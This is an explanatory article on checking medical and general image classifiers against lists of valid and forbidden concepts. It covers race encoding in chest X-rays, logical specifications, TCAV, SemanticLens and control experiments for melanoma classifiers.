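In 2011, Andrew Beck and colleagues studied microscope images of breast tumours. Pathologists grade these tumours by a few properties of the cancer cells, using criteria that have changed little since the 1920s. Beck's program measured 6,642 features of the cancer cells and of the stroma, the supporting tissue around them. The resulting score predicted survival among 248 patients in the Netherlands and 328 in Vancouver, even after accounting for known clinical factors. Three features of the stroma were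 more closely associated with survival than the features of the cancer cells.

The stroma is a valid concept that experts would probably have missed, since a concept list based on the grading rules would have left it out. But programmers had defined all 6,642 measurements, so the researchers could look up which ones mattered. With a neural network, someone would first have to work out what the unlisted concept was.

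Retinal photographs are weaker evidence that experts can't list the concepts beforehand. Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in 2018 that a network could tell a patient's sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97 and estimate age to within about three years on average. It could also estimate blood pressure and, less accurately, whether the patient smoked. Doctors were surprised that the eye reveals these traits, but the traits themselves are familiar. Anyone listing the concepts expected in a model that predicts heart attacks would include all four. Reliance on sex would be more suspicious in a model that grades eye disease, but an expert could have written that down beforehand too.

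The third example comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself. Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its activations for concept directions that were common in its own games but not in human ones, and kept those that they could teach to another network. They used these concepts to make puzzles for four grandmasters, who all solved more of them after studying AlphaZero's moves. The sample is small, and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the unlisted concepts in this example did come from inside a neural network. Chess players, unlike doctors, can also find out quickly whether an unfamiliar idea works, by seeing whether it wins games.

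These cases are a good reason to investigate an unlisted concept before rejecting a model that relies on it. Beck's finding became convincing because it held in a second group of patients and added information to what doctors already knew. An auditor could require the same evidence for any unlisted concept. In Dreyer and colleagues' procedure, a person inspects components that match nothing on the list and adds them to either the valid or the spurious concepts.

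How strict the list is should depend on the field. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for looser or tighter control of what a model learns depending on how well people understand the domain. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the idea, but the principle is sensible. Dermatologists have studied moles for a long time, so a surprising concept is more likely to be an artefact in a melanoma classifier than in a model of protein folding.

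Investigation takes a lot of work, however. Dreyer and colleagues checked a general image classifier on 26 further categories, and in every category some of the components that mattered matched no valid concept. If this is typical, almost every audit will produce many cases for experts to examine. While they do so, someone has to decide whether to use the model. Patients lose out if that person holds back a model that relies on a valid concept or allows one that relies on an invalid concept. Some investigations will also end without a verdict, like the search for what reveals a patient's sex in the retina.

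As with any doubtful case, the developers should write down in advance what evidence would justify adding an unlisted concept. Once they add it, the expanded list is no longer an advance specification for that model, but it is for the next one.

### A forbidden concept that nobody can remove

Race is probably the most thoroughly studied forbidden concept in medical imaging. Radiologists generally believed that they couldn't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and that this made their work racially neutral. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including in tests at other hospitals.

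Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the cue the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Bone density differs between groups on average, but removing the brightest parts of the image barely changed the results. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They still did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. The researchers never found a specific feature that explained the results.

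A developer therefore can't remove race from an X-ray by cropping, as they could a hospital marker. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cropped X-rays to the lungs before training a diagnostic network. On data from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the network's activations fell from 0.623 to 0.593, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. On data from the original hospital, the AUC didn't fall at all.

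The underlying concern is unequal errors. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that classifiers more often labelled ill patients as healthy if they belonged to under-served groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a newer model recognised demographic traits better than radiologists did and also had larger error gaps between groups. Showing that a model makes unequal errors because it recognises race would require showing that it uses race, and Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, pointed out that it was unclear how to establish this.

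The best evidence for a link comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from one hospital, with different tasks and training methods. Networks that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race when the task was to find fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise healthy X-rays. At new hospitals, models that encoded less about demographics were often the fairer ones. But these correlations don't show that encoding causes the gaps. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023) describes a way to investigate this by varying how strongly a model encodes a trait and checking whether the gaps change with it.

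More recent work points the other way. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, subtracted from each model's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a trait. Then they retrained the diagnostic classifier and measured how much its AUC dropped. These are averages over six models:

| Trait | AUC for reading it from the activations | Drop in diagnostic AUC after removal |
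|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

So the traits that were easiest to read mattered least. However, a nonlinear network could still predict race from the cleaned activations with an AUC of 0.91. The classifier was also retrained, so a small drop shows that it can work without the trait, but doesn't quite show that the original classifier didn't use it.

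Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, compared classifiers built on different layers of one network. The early layers encoded race most weakly, but the classifiers built on them had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Yang and colleagues compared error rates, which depend on the threshold above which a model reports a disease, while Kim's and Gupta's teams compared AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) measured both for 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a significant difference in AUC between race groups. But at a shared threshold, 107 of the models at one hospital had significantly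 different rates of false alarms, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median difference of 6 per 100. The pattern was the same even for classifiers built on an untrained network with random weights.

How strongly a model's activations encode race is only weak evidence of whether it treats patients unequally, though Yang's results are a good reason to look more closely at a model that encodes race strongly. "Must not encode race" is a bad entry because developers can't achieve it and it may not reduce the gaps. "Must not rely on race" is better, but a model could meet it and still give one group far more false alarms because of where the threshold lies, so developers need a separate requirement for error rates in each group.

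### Permitted concepts that stand in for forbidden ones

A model that doesn't use race can still rely on something closely connected to it. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) describes a well-known example, a widely used American algorithm for choosing patients who need extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of illness. This underestimated how ill Black patients were, and correcting it substantially raised the share of Black patients chosen for extra help. "Cost of care" looks harmless, so someone checking a list only for forbidden words would not have flagged it.

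Several permitted concepts can also reveal more together than any one does alone. In the experiments by Gichoya and colleagues, age, sex, diagnoses and body build combined predicted race with an AUC of 0.65, which was higher than for body-mass index or diagnoses alone, though far lower than for the images. Checking entries one at a time can therefore miss a proxy. The sample list for skin lesions has a similar problem because it permits "position on the body". Melanomas are more common on the trunk in men and on the legs in women, so this entry gives the classifier some information about the patient's sex.

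Banning everything that correlates with a forbidden trait would be a poor solution. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together from the activations, the diagnostic AUC fell by 0.026, and the gaps between the sexes and between age groups didn't narrow. Heart failure often enlarges the heart and causes fluid to collect in the chest, so it is medically relevant to a model that detects these findings.

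A more useful check is to test the concept within each group separately. If signs of heart failure help predict an enlarged heart among both Black and White patients, they carry medical information that race doesn't explain. If a concept helps only when the groups are mixed, it is probably a stand-in for group membership, much as the pneumonia network scored best when the test mixed patients from different hospitals. The auditor should also check whether the concept means the same thing in each group. Cost of care might predict illness within each group and still be a bad measure, because the same cost goes with more illness in one group than in the other.

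## How is a trained model compared with the list?

An auditor can start from the list by taking one concept, such as "ruler", finding out how the model represents it, and testing how that representation relates to the model's answers. An auditor can also start from the model by going through its components one by one and checking whether each matches a concept on the list. Only the second approach can find unlisted concepts, but it depends on a person or program describing each component correctly.

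Either way, an entry such as "should rely on an irregular border" has to become something that a computer can check.

### Entries as formulas

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, propose a small logical language for this purpose, called Con_spec. It has two basic statements, or predicates:

- predict(c) is true of a picture if the model's answer is the class c.
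- A > B is true of a picture if concept A is more strongly present than concept B in the model's representation of it.

Users can combine these with "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then". For a classifier of animals and vehicles, one requirement might be:

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

The formula means that whenever the model answers "truck", wheels must be more strongly present than ears. Because it compares two concepts, nobody has to decide how strong "wheels" must be to count as present. The language also has a shorthand, hasCon(A), which is true if A is stronger than every concept in a comparison set. In practice, this set contains concepts unrelated to the picture.

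Evaluating such a formula requires a number for the strength of each concept. Mangal and colleagues get these numbers from CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns a picture into 512 numbers and a caption into another 512, and it was trained to make the two sets close when the caption fits the picture. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

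For the concept "metallic", the researchers wrote several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and averaged their CLIP embeddings. This average serves as the concept direction, so they didn't need labeled pictures. They then fitted a linear map from the classifier's activations for a picture to CLIP's embedding of the same picture. The strength of "metallic" in a picture is the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and the concept direction.

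Mangal and colleagues tried this on a classifier that was about 97% accurate on RIVAL10, a collection of 26,000 pictures in ten classes. People had marked 18 attributes in these pictures, and the researchers called an attribute relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of the class's training pictures. Six attributes were relevant to trucks (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve were not. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gave 72 requirements for trucks, and the same procedure gave 522 for all ten classes. In real use, the researchers expect experts to write the requirements.

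On test pictures of trucks, most of the requirements held consistently, but those involving text did not. The researchers then tried to prove some of the requirements mathematically, using a solver to search for counterexamples, such as a set of activations for which the classifier answers "truck" although the concept "ears" is stronger than "wheels". If a region of possible activations contains no counterexample, the requirement holds for every picture whose activations fall in that region, including pictures outside the test set. Each search took at most a few seconds because the classifier's last layer is linear.

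The proofs worked only in small regions. The researchers began with a region that covered the full range of each activation among pictures classified as trucks. There, the solver found large violations of some requirements, such as "wheels > coloured eyes". The violations shrank when the researchers left out misclassified pictures, and shrank again when they divided the trucks into 11 groups with similar activations, each with its own region. Two of the 11 regions had no violations, but each contained only a single point.

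A counterexample doesn't necessarily reveal a flaw in the classifier, because the regions include combinations of activations that no real photograph would produce. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to this. The result also depends on CLIP. If CLIP represents "metallic" inaccurately, the proof is about the wrong concept.

A more basic limitation is that these formulas describe what the activations encode when the model gives a certain answer, not what the answer relies on. A classifier that recognised trucks by the road beneath them could satisfy the truck formula, which Mangal and colleagues present as a check that the model answers "truck" for the right reasons. Pictures of trucks contain wheels, and the activations may encode the wheels even if the classifier doesn't use them. A classifier can also violate a formula without relying on the wrong concept. Suppose a dermatologist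 wrote "predict(melanoma) ⇒ irregular border > ruler". A photograph with a large ruler and a faint border could violate this formula even if the classifier ignored the ruler.

### Patterns of activation instead of concepts

Some researchers avoid the difficulty of translating concepts by writing specifications that don't use them. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, record only whether each neuron is on (its output is positive) or off. Their specification for a class lists the neurons that are nearly always on for that class and those that are nearly always off.

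In one example, a network of six neurons sorts 20 points into two classes. For all ten points in one class, neurons 1, 4 and 6 were on and neurons 3 and 5 were off, while neuron 2 varied. The pattern for this class is therefore "on, either, off, on, off, on".

For a network that reads handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues included a neuron in a digit's pattern if it was in the same state for at least 99% of the training images of that digit. The pattern for the digit 1 fitted 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) and no images of other digits. A verification program then proved that the network classifies every possible input with this pattern as a 1. The more common kind of proof shows that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of a reference image changes slightly. Such proofs covered none of the test images, because two handwritten 1s differ by much more.

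This guarantee is far broader than the one Mangal and colleagues obtained, but Geng and colleagues derived the pattern from the trained network instead of specifying it beforehand. If a melanoma classifier relied on rulers, its pattern for "melanoma" would probably include neurons that respond to rulers, and the proof could still succeed. An activation pattern is useful for recognising when a model is working in its usual way, but it can't show whether that way is acceptable.

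### Searching for pictures that break a rule

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, return to concepts that people can name. They are sceptical of relying on CLIP, which may confuse concepts that look similar, such as a circle and an octagon. Instead, they train a probe for each concept on one of the classifier's own layers and leave the classifier itself unchanged. They then look for pictures that break a rule such as:

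red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign

The method adapts adversarial attacks, which make small changes to a picture, often too small for people to notice, until a model's answer changes. An ordinary attack on a picture of a stop sign succeeds as soon as the answer is no longer "stop sign". If the attack worked by making the network register less red, which it might, the new answer is consistent with the rule. A concept-based attack succeeds only if the answer is no longer "stop sign" while the probes still detect "red" and "octagonal".

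The search needs a number that it can gradually reduce, so Dankworth and Schwalbe use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In one common version, the truth value of "A and B" is the smaller of A and B, and the truth value of "if A then B" is the larger of 1 − A and B. Suppose the probes give 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "octagonal", and the network gives 0.95 for "stop sign". Then "red and octagonal" has the value 0.8, and the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" has the value max(1 − 0.8, 0.95) = 0.95. If a small change to the picture lowers "stop sign" to 0.3 without changing the probes' values, the rule's value drops to 0.3.

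The attack can also target the rule "if not octagonal, then not a stop sign". It may find a picture that the network still classifies as a stop sign although the octagon probe no longer responds. An ordinary attack would never report this picture, because the classification hasn't changed. The picture suggests that the network can recognise a stop sign without its shape, so this attack comes closer to testing reliance on the shape than a Con_spec formula does. But the changed pixels may have affected only the probe, while the rest of the network still detects an octagon.

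The 2025 paper contains theory and plans but no experiments. In a follow-up with the same main title, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) retrained networks on the rule-breaking pictures to see whether this would remove shortcuts. They used a collection of German traffic signs and pasted small coloured rectangles into the pictures, tied to particular classes, so that a network could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. The table gives the average F1 scores of five networks on the original data:

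| Network | Before retraining | After retraining on ordinary attacks | After retraining on rule-breaking attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from retraining on attacks of any kind, and the rules added at most 0.02. For ResNet-8, this is less than the typical variation between runs. A control experiment gives some evidence that the small advantage is real. Networks retrained on pictures altered to obey the rules more closely did no better than those retrained on ordinary attacks, except for a slight gain with VGG-16. Retraining on rule-breaking pictures also left the vision transformer weaker against ordinary attacks, where it scored 0.676, compared with 0.885 after retraining on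 ordinary attacks.

Dankworth and colleagues also applied the method to a language model that detects security flaws in code, using probes for five concepts related to memory safety. Retraining on ordinary attacks reduced the model's F1 score from 0.569 to 0.423, while retraining on rule-breaking examples raised it to 0.587. Scores varied by about 0.04 between runs, so that increase may not be a real improvement, but the model clearly scored higher after retraining on rule-breaking examples than on ordinary attacks.

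Dankworth and colleagues decided against using the share of rules that a model satisfies as their main audit measure. A rule of the form "if red and octagonal, then stop sign" counts as satisfied whenever the probes detect no red or no octagon. A network that relied only on the coloured rectangles might therefore satisfy every rule without using any of the concepts in the rules.

### Testing one concept at a time

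Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, measures how the model's output responds to a concept. Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in 2018. To test whether a melanoma classifier is sensitive to rulers, an auditor would:

1. Collect some pictures with rulers and some random pictures, and train a linear probe to tell their activations apart at one layer. The probe's weights give a concept direction v.
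2. Take a photograph of a melanoma and calculate how the melanoma score would change if its activations z moved a tiny step in that direction. If h is the part of the network after this layer, the rate of change is ∇h(z) · v.
3. Repeat this for many photographs of melanomas. The TCAV score is the share for which the melanoma score would rise.

If the melanoma score would rise for 80 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Even a meaningless direction can get a high TCAV score by chance, so the auditor repeats the test with different random pictures. The auditor then compares the results with the scores of directions that separate one random set of pictures from another.

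Dreyer and colleagues point out that TCAV, unlike a probe, measures whether the model uses the concept. But the score counts how often the output would rise, not by how much. A ruler that slightly raises the output for 80 photographs gets the same score as one that decides the diagnosis in all 80. The test also shifts the model's activations rather than adding a ruler to the photograph. Whether audits like this give the right answer is a separate question.

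An auditor could test a skin-lesion classifier in this way for the concepts on the sample list, such as rulers, band-aids, body hair and ink. The classifier could pass all of these tests even if it relied on the colour cast of one clinic's camera. Con_spec formulas and rules about traffic signs have the same limit, since each covers only the concepts that appear in it. An auditor can tell from a low completeness score that the listed concepts don't account for the model's answers, but not what is missing.

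### Starting from the components

SemanticLens, the method Dreyer and colleagues used for their melanoma and ox audits, instead describes every component in a layer first and then compares the descriptions with the list. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute where the method was developed, offers an online demonstration.

The audit has four steps:

1. **Example pictures.** For each neuron, the program finds the pictures that activate it most, typically 30 for a general image classifier and 20 for the melanoma classifier. It crops each one to the part that the neuron responds to, so that a ruler neuron isn't described by the mole next to the ruler.
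2. **A shared space.** A vision-language model such as CLIP turns each cropped picture into a set of numbers, and the program averages them. The same model turns the names of the listed concepts into numbers, so the program can compare neurons with words. For the melanoma classifier, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.
3. **Alignment scores.** The program measures the cosine similarity between a neuron and every concept on the list, and subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty label. The highest result among the valid concepts is the neuron's valid score, and the highest among the spurious concepts is its spurious score.
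4. **Relevance.** Working backwards from the model's output, the program estimates how much each neuron contributed to a decision. A spurious neuron matters only if the model uses it.

The empty label is needed because CLIP finds some similarity between almost any picture and any text. Suppose a neuron has a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler", 0.18 to "irregular border" and 0.20 to the empty label, and that these are the closest spurious and valid concepts. Its spurious score is 0.31 − 0.20 = +0.11, and its valid score is 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02. The neuron therefore matches a forbidden concept and no expected one. The table adds two more invented neurons:

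| Neuron | Closest valid concept | Closest spurious concept | Empty label | Valid score | Spurious score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Irregular border, 0.18 | Ruler, 0.31 | 0.20 | −0.02 | +0.11 | Spurious |
| B | Blue-white veil, 0.29 | Ink marks, 0.17 | 0.20 | +0.09 | −0.03 | Valid |
| C | Asymmetric shape, 0.19 | Body hair, 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.01 | −0.04 | Unexpected |

This approach differs from TCAV in how it treats neuron C, which matches nothing on the list. The audit still reports the neuron, along with its example pictures and its relevance. If the neuron contributes a lot to the diagnosis, a person can look at the pictures and try to work out what they have in common, such as a colour cast.

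SemanticLens has only two lists, so conditional entries such as the ruler don't fit well. It would mark a ruler neuron as spurious even if the classifier used it only to measure the lesion, and the auditor would need a further test to find out how the classifier used it.

The descriptions are also imperfect. Dreyer and colleagues tested them by generating pictures for each possible label and measuring how strongly the neurons responded. A label scored 1 if the neuron responded more strongly to its pictures than to those for any other label, and 0 if it responded to them least. Across five networks and three vocabularies, average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.77, compared with 0.06 to 0.25 for randomly chosen labels. Two earlier methods of labelling neurons did about as well overall. A component's label is therefore a good starting point, but an auditor should look at the example pictures before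 acting on it.

### Oxen, shovels and screwdrivers

The ox audit used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The valid concepts included curved horns, hooves, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. The spurious ones included grassland, sky, carts, wheels, watermarks and "Indian person". The audit found that neurons for horns and for short, rough fur contributed to the answer "ox", but so did neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. Many of the photographs of oxen show farmers at work, so these things often appear with oxen.

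Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether these cues affected the output. They generated pictures that contained the spurious concepts but no ox, and compared the classifier's "ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for real photographs of oxen. When a picture contained one spurious concept, the scores were easy to tell apart, with an AUC above 0.98. When it contained all three, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The classifier therefore relied on these cues, but no single cue was enough to make it mistake a picture for an ox.

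A comparison with a second network, VGG-16, is better evidence that the audit identified the right components. The audit found cart and savanna neurons in both networks, but a palm-tree neuron only in the first. When the researchers replaced the savanna in the generated pictures with palm trees, the first network reacted much more strongly than VGG-16, as one would expect from the audit.

The first network also relied on invalid concepts in all 26 of the further ImageNet classes. It used snow to recognise shovels, children to recognise screwdrivers and Black people to recognise steel drums. The last of these could lead to unfair treatment if a similar network were used to make decisions about people.

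How bad this result looks depends partly on the lists. The valid concepts for "red fox" included "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", so a background that was a mismatch for the shovel could count as valid for the fox. The list for "beer glass" included "cold glass touch", which no photograph can show. Children are clearly irrelevant to what a screwdriver is, but some of the other mismatches might disappear if an expert wrote the lists more carefully.

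A neuron can also fail to match because it responds to several concepts. In an older ImageNet classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that helped to recognise both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers, a breed of dog. The average of its example pictures may resemble neither. VGG-16 had many such neurons and matched the valid concepts less well, while larger and more accurate networks generally matched them better. A low match can therefore mean either that a model uses the wrong concepts or that its neurons are hard to describe. Sparse autoencoders might help with the second problem, and Dreyer and colleagues note that SemanticLens can also be applied to autoencoder features.

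### Repairing the melanoma classifier

In the melanoma classifier, the audit found the expected concepts, such as blue-white veil and irregular streaks, alongside the artefact neurons for scale bars, band-aids and reddened skin. According to the relevance scores, reddened skin and blue band-aids counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and scale bars counted slightly more towards "melanoma". The test set had no melanomas with band-aids or strongly reddened skin, so the shortcut is understandable, but it is dangerous because the classifier could miss a melanoma next to a band-aid.

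Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. First, they pruned the network by switching off the 40 of the 512 neurons in the next-to-last layer that they had labelled as artefacts. Second, they retrained the network on altered data. Before retraining, they looked at which training pictures activated the labelled neurons and removed those that contained artefacts. They then pasted artificial artefacts onto the remaining pictures at random, so that artefacts no longer carried any information about the diagnosis.

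Both repairs raised accuracy on test pictures without artefacts, especially for melanomas, where reported accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the classifier didn't need the artefacts to do well on ordinary pictures.

The two repairs differed much more when the researchers added artefacts to clean test pictures. They pasted in rulers and band-aids cut from other photographs, or tinted the whole picture red. Pruning made the classifier only slightly less sensitive to these changes. With the red tint, for example, the pruned classifier's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining strongly reduced sensitivity to all three artefacts.

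The effect of the tint is surprising, because the audit had found that reddened skin counts towards "not melanoma". A red tint should have made that answer more common and raised accuracy on these lesions. The tint colours the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it may have affected the classifier in a way that has little to do with the reddened-skin neuron.

If artefacts had affected the diagnosis only through the 40 labelled neurons, pruning those neurons should have removed most of the model's sensitivity to artefacts. It didn't, so the rest of the network probably carried much of the same information, like the redundant cues in the COVID-19 X-rays. An auditor who finds a ruler neuron therefore has good reason to suspect that the model relies on rulers, but can't assume that the neuron accounts for all of that reliance.

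## How reliable is such a comparison?

Researchers can test an audit by running it on classifiers whose target they already know. In the most thorough such test on melanoma classifiers, an audit correctly identified three concepts every time, but only after an earlier version of the test had failed. The same audit reported significant effects in classifiers that had learned nothing about melanoma. Audits do worst when nobody has named the misleading cue beforehand, and their results can change with the example pictures, the labels and the correlations in the data.

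### Classifiers with a known target

Rahman and colleagues audited melanoma classifiers by changing one concept in a picture at a time and measuring the effect on the melanoma score. Real photographs are hard to edit this way, so they trained a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce a picture. This model takes seven numbers as input, one for each feature on the seven-point checklist. To test irregular pigmentation, for example, they raised its number from 0 to 1 while keeping the starting noise and the other six numbers fixed.

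A second network, trained separately on experts' labels, measured changes in the generated pictures. It confirmed four of the seven settings: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and regressed areas. Each of these raised the reading for its own concept more than any other setting did. But the settings also affected other concepts. The pigmentation setting raised the pigmentation reading by 3.2 standard deviations and the blue-white veil reading by 7.2. A classifier that responds to this setting might therefore be responding partly to the veil.

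The researchers then trained control classifiers. A positive control learns to detect one concept, such as blue-white veil, so a good audit should name that concept. A negative control learns from randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so it can't learn what a melanoma looks like, and a good audit should find almost nothing.

Before the first run, they wrote down what would count as a pass. They would audit every classifier from four starting points, each a set of values for the seven concepts. A positive control would pass if its own concept had the largest significant positive effect from at least three starting points. The negative control would pass if its largest effect was less than a quarter of the typical largest effect in the melanoma classifiers.

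### The first controls were faulty

The audit failed. It identified the pigmentation control's target from all four starting points, but never the veil control's.

The fault lay mainly in how the researchers had built the veil control, a classifier trained to separate the quarter of pictures with the highest veil labels from the quarter with the lowest. A blue-white veil is rare, and only 41 of 33,126 pictures had a label of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups therefore hardly differed in veil (by 0.33 standard deviations) and differed much more in blood vessels (by 1.22). The classifier probably relied on the vessels, and the audit reported vessels and pigmentation as its strongest cues. TCAV passed the same control, but this doesn't count in its favor because its example pictures of "veil" came from the same misleading labels.

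For the next test, the researchers paired each picture that had a high label for a concept with one that had a low label for it but the same diagnosis and similar labels for the other six concepts. The paired pictures differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.158 in any other. The researchers trained four classifiers for each of the four confirmed concepts, and the audit found the right target for all 16.

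The network that labelled the pictures for these controls had also labelled the pictures used to train the diffusion model. If it had labelled something else as pigmentation, the same error would have affected both the controls and the audit, and their results would have matched despite it. The researchers therefore built new controls with labels from the second network. The audit found the target for all 12 controls covering pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation. Regressed areas had only 37 training pairs, too few to test.

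These totals overstate the evidence. The four classifiers for each concept learned from the same pairs and differed only in random seed or architecture, so Rahman and colleagues count each concept, rather than each classifier, as one piece of evidence. By that count, the audit passed for three concepts with both sets of labels. The two labelling networks had also learned from the same collection of expert-labelled pictures, so they may share some errors.

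TCAV found the target for 11 of the 16 matched controls and failed for all four vision transformers and one other network. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. In the last layers of two network designs, moving along a concept direction has the same effect on the output for every picture, so the TCAV score is always exactly 0 or 1. TCAV might do better at other layers or in another version.

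A much simpler method also found all 16 targets. It used a statistical formula to predict each classifier's score on real pictures from the second network's concept readings. But matching the pictures had removed most of the correlations between concepts, which are the usual source of error in such a formula. On the actual melanoma classifiers, the formula gave blood vessels the most weight, while the audit found the strongest response to pigmentation. Although the audit had passed every control, further analysis suggested that it had underestimated the effect of blood vessels, because changing the vessel setting also changed other concepts that lowered the score.

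### Findings in classifiers with nothing to find

The negative control failed once the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the spread of its scores. Before that adjustment, its largest effect was only 0.09, compared with a typical 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers, but its scores hardly varied from one picture to another, whatever the pictures showed. After the adjustment, its largest effect was 0.47 times the typical one, well above the limit of a quarter.

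They then trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels. Across all 18, 13% of the tests showed a significant positive effect. Four of these classifiers would have passed the original rule as pigmentation detectors, and one as a pigment-network detector. All of them started from networks already trained on ordinary photographs, which may be why they reacted to visible changes such as darker patches.

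The results from such classifiers form a null distribution, the range of results an audit gives when there is nothing to find. A finding about a real classifier should stand out from this range. After adjustment for spread, the average response of six melanoma classifiers to pigmentation was 1.01, while 95% of the shuffled-label classifiers scored below 0.88. The response to pigmentation also held up in all 15 classifiers trained on the original dataset with different seeds and architectures, and in all six trained on another dataset. The response to regressed areas also stood out, but it was clear in only one of the six classifiers trained on the second dataset.

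Eighteen classifiers are still a small comparison group. If a melanoma classifier were no different from them, it would have a one in 19 chance (about 5.3%) of scoring highest, so even the top score wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level.

Neuroscientists learned a similar lesson in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects comparable results from neural networks. In one example, a probe on a version of BERT with random weights classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network before believing a result. For a medical audit, shuffling the labels is probably a harder test than randomising the weights, because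 the network keeps the useful visual features it learned earlier.

### What fixing the rules beforehand added

Rahman and colleagues wrote each of their eight rules into the analysis code before the run that tested it. This mattered most when the audit failed. The veil control was badly built, so they could easily have dropped it and reported only the successful pigmentation control. Because the rule was fixed, they had to report that the audit had failed and that the matched controls were a second attempt. Similarly, the minimum of 50 pairs meant that regressed areas counted as not passed instead of being left out of the results.

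The safeguard has gaps. The researchers designed the matched controls after they knew why the first test had failed, and they didn't register the rules with an outside body. For the later rules, the code printed a digital fingerprint, a string of characters calculated from the text. The fingerprint can reveal whether someone has changed a rule, but it doesn't prove when the rule was written.

The measure that best separated the matched controls from the shuffled-label classifiers was also introduced after the results were known. It is the target concept's lead over the next strongest concept, divided by the spread of the classifier's scores. For pigment network and blood vessels, all 16 matched controls scored higher than every shuffled-label classifier. For regressed areas, the lead was close to zero. The measure looks useful, but it needs to be tested on new classifiers with a threshold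 chosen in advance.

### When nobody has named the cue

All of these tests concerned seven concepts that the researchers had listed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, had already studied what happens when the list omits the shortcut a classifier relies on. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures as a shortcut. To confirm that a classifier relied on the shortcut, they added it to clean pictures and checked that the classifier switched its answer to the category linked with that shortcut more than 85% of the time.

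TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers specifically tested for them, but it missed the blur even then. When they tested only legitimate concepts, a classifier that relied on the tag looked much like one that didn't. Heatmaps often highlighted the tag even in classifiers that ignored it.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw no explanation gave the classifiers with a shortcut a median rating of 4. The median was 2 among people who knew which shortcuts to look for and saw TCAV results, and 3 in every other group that saw explanations. This is fairly direct support for listing forbidden concepts, at least for cues that people can see.

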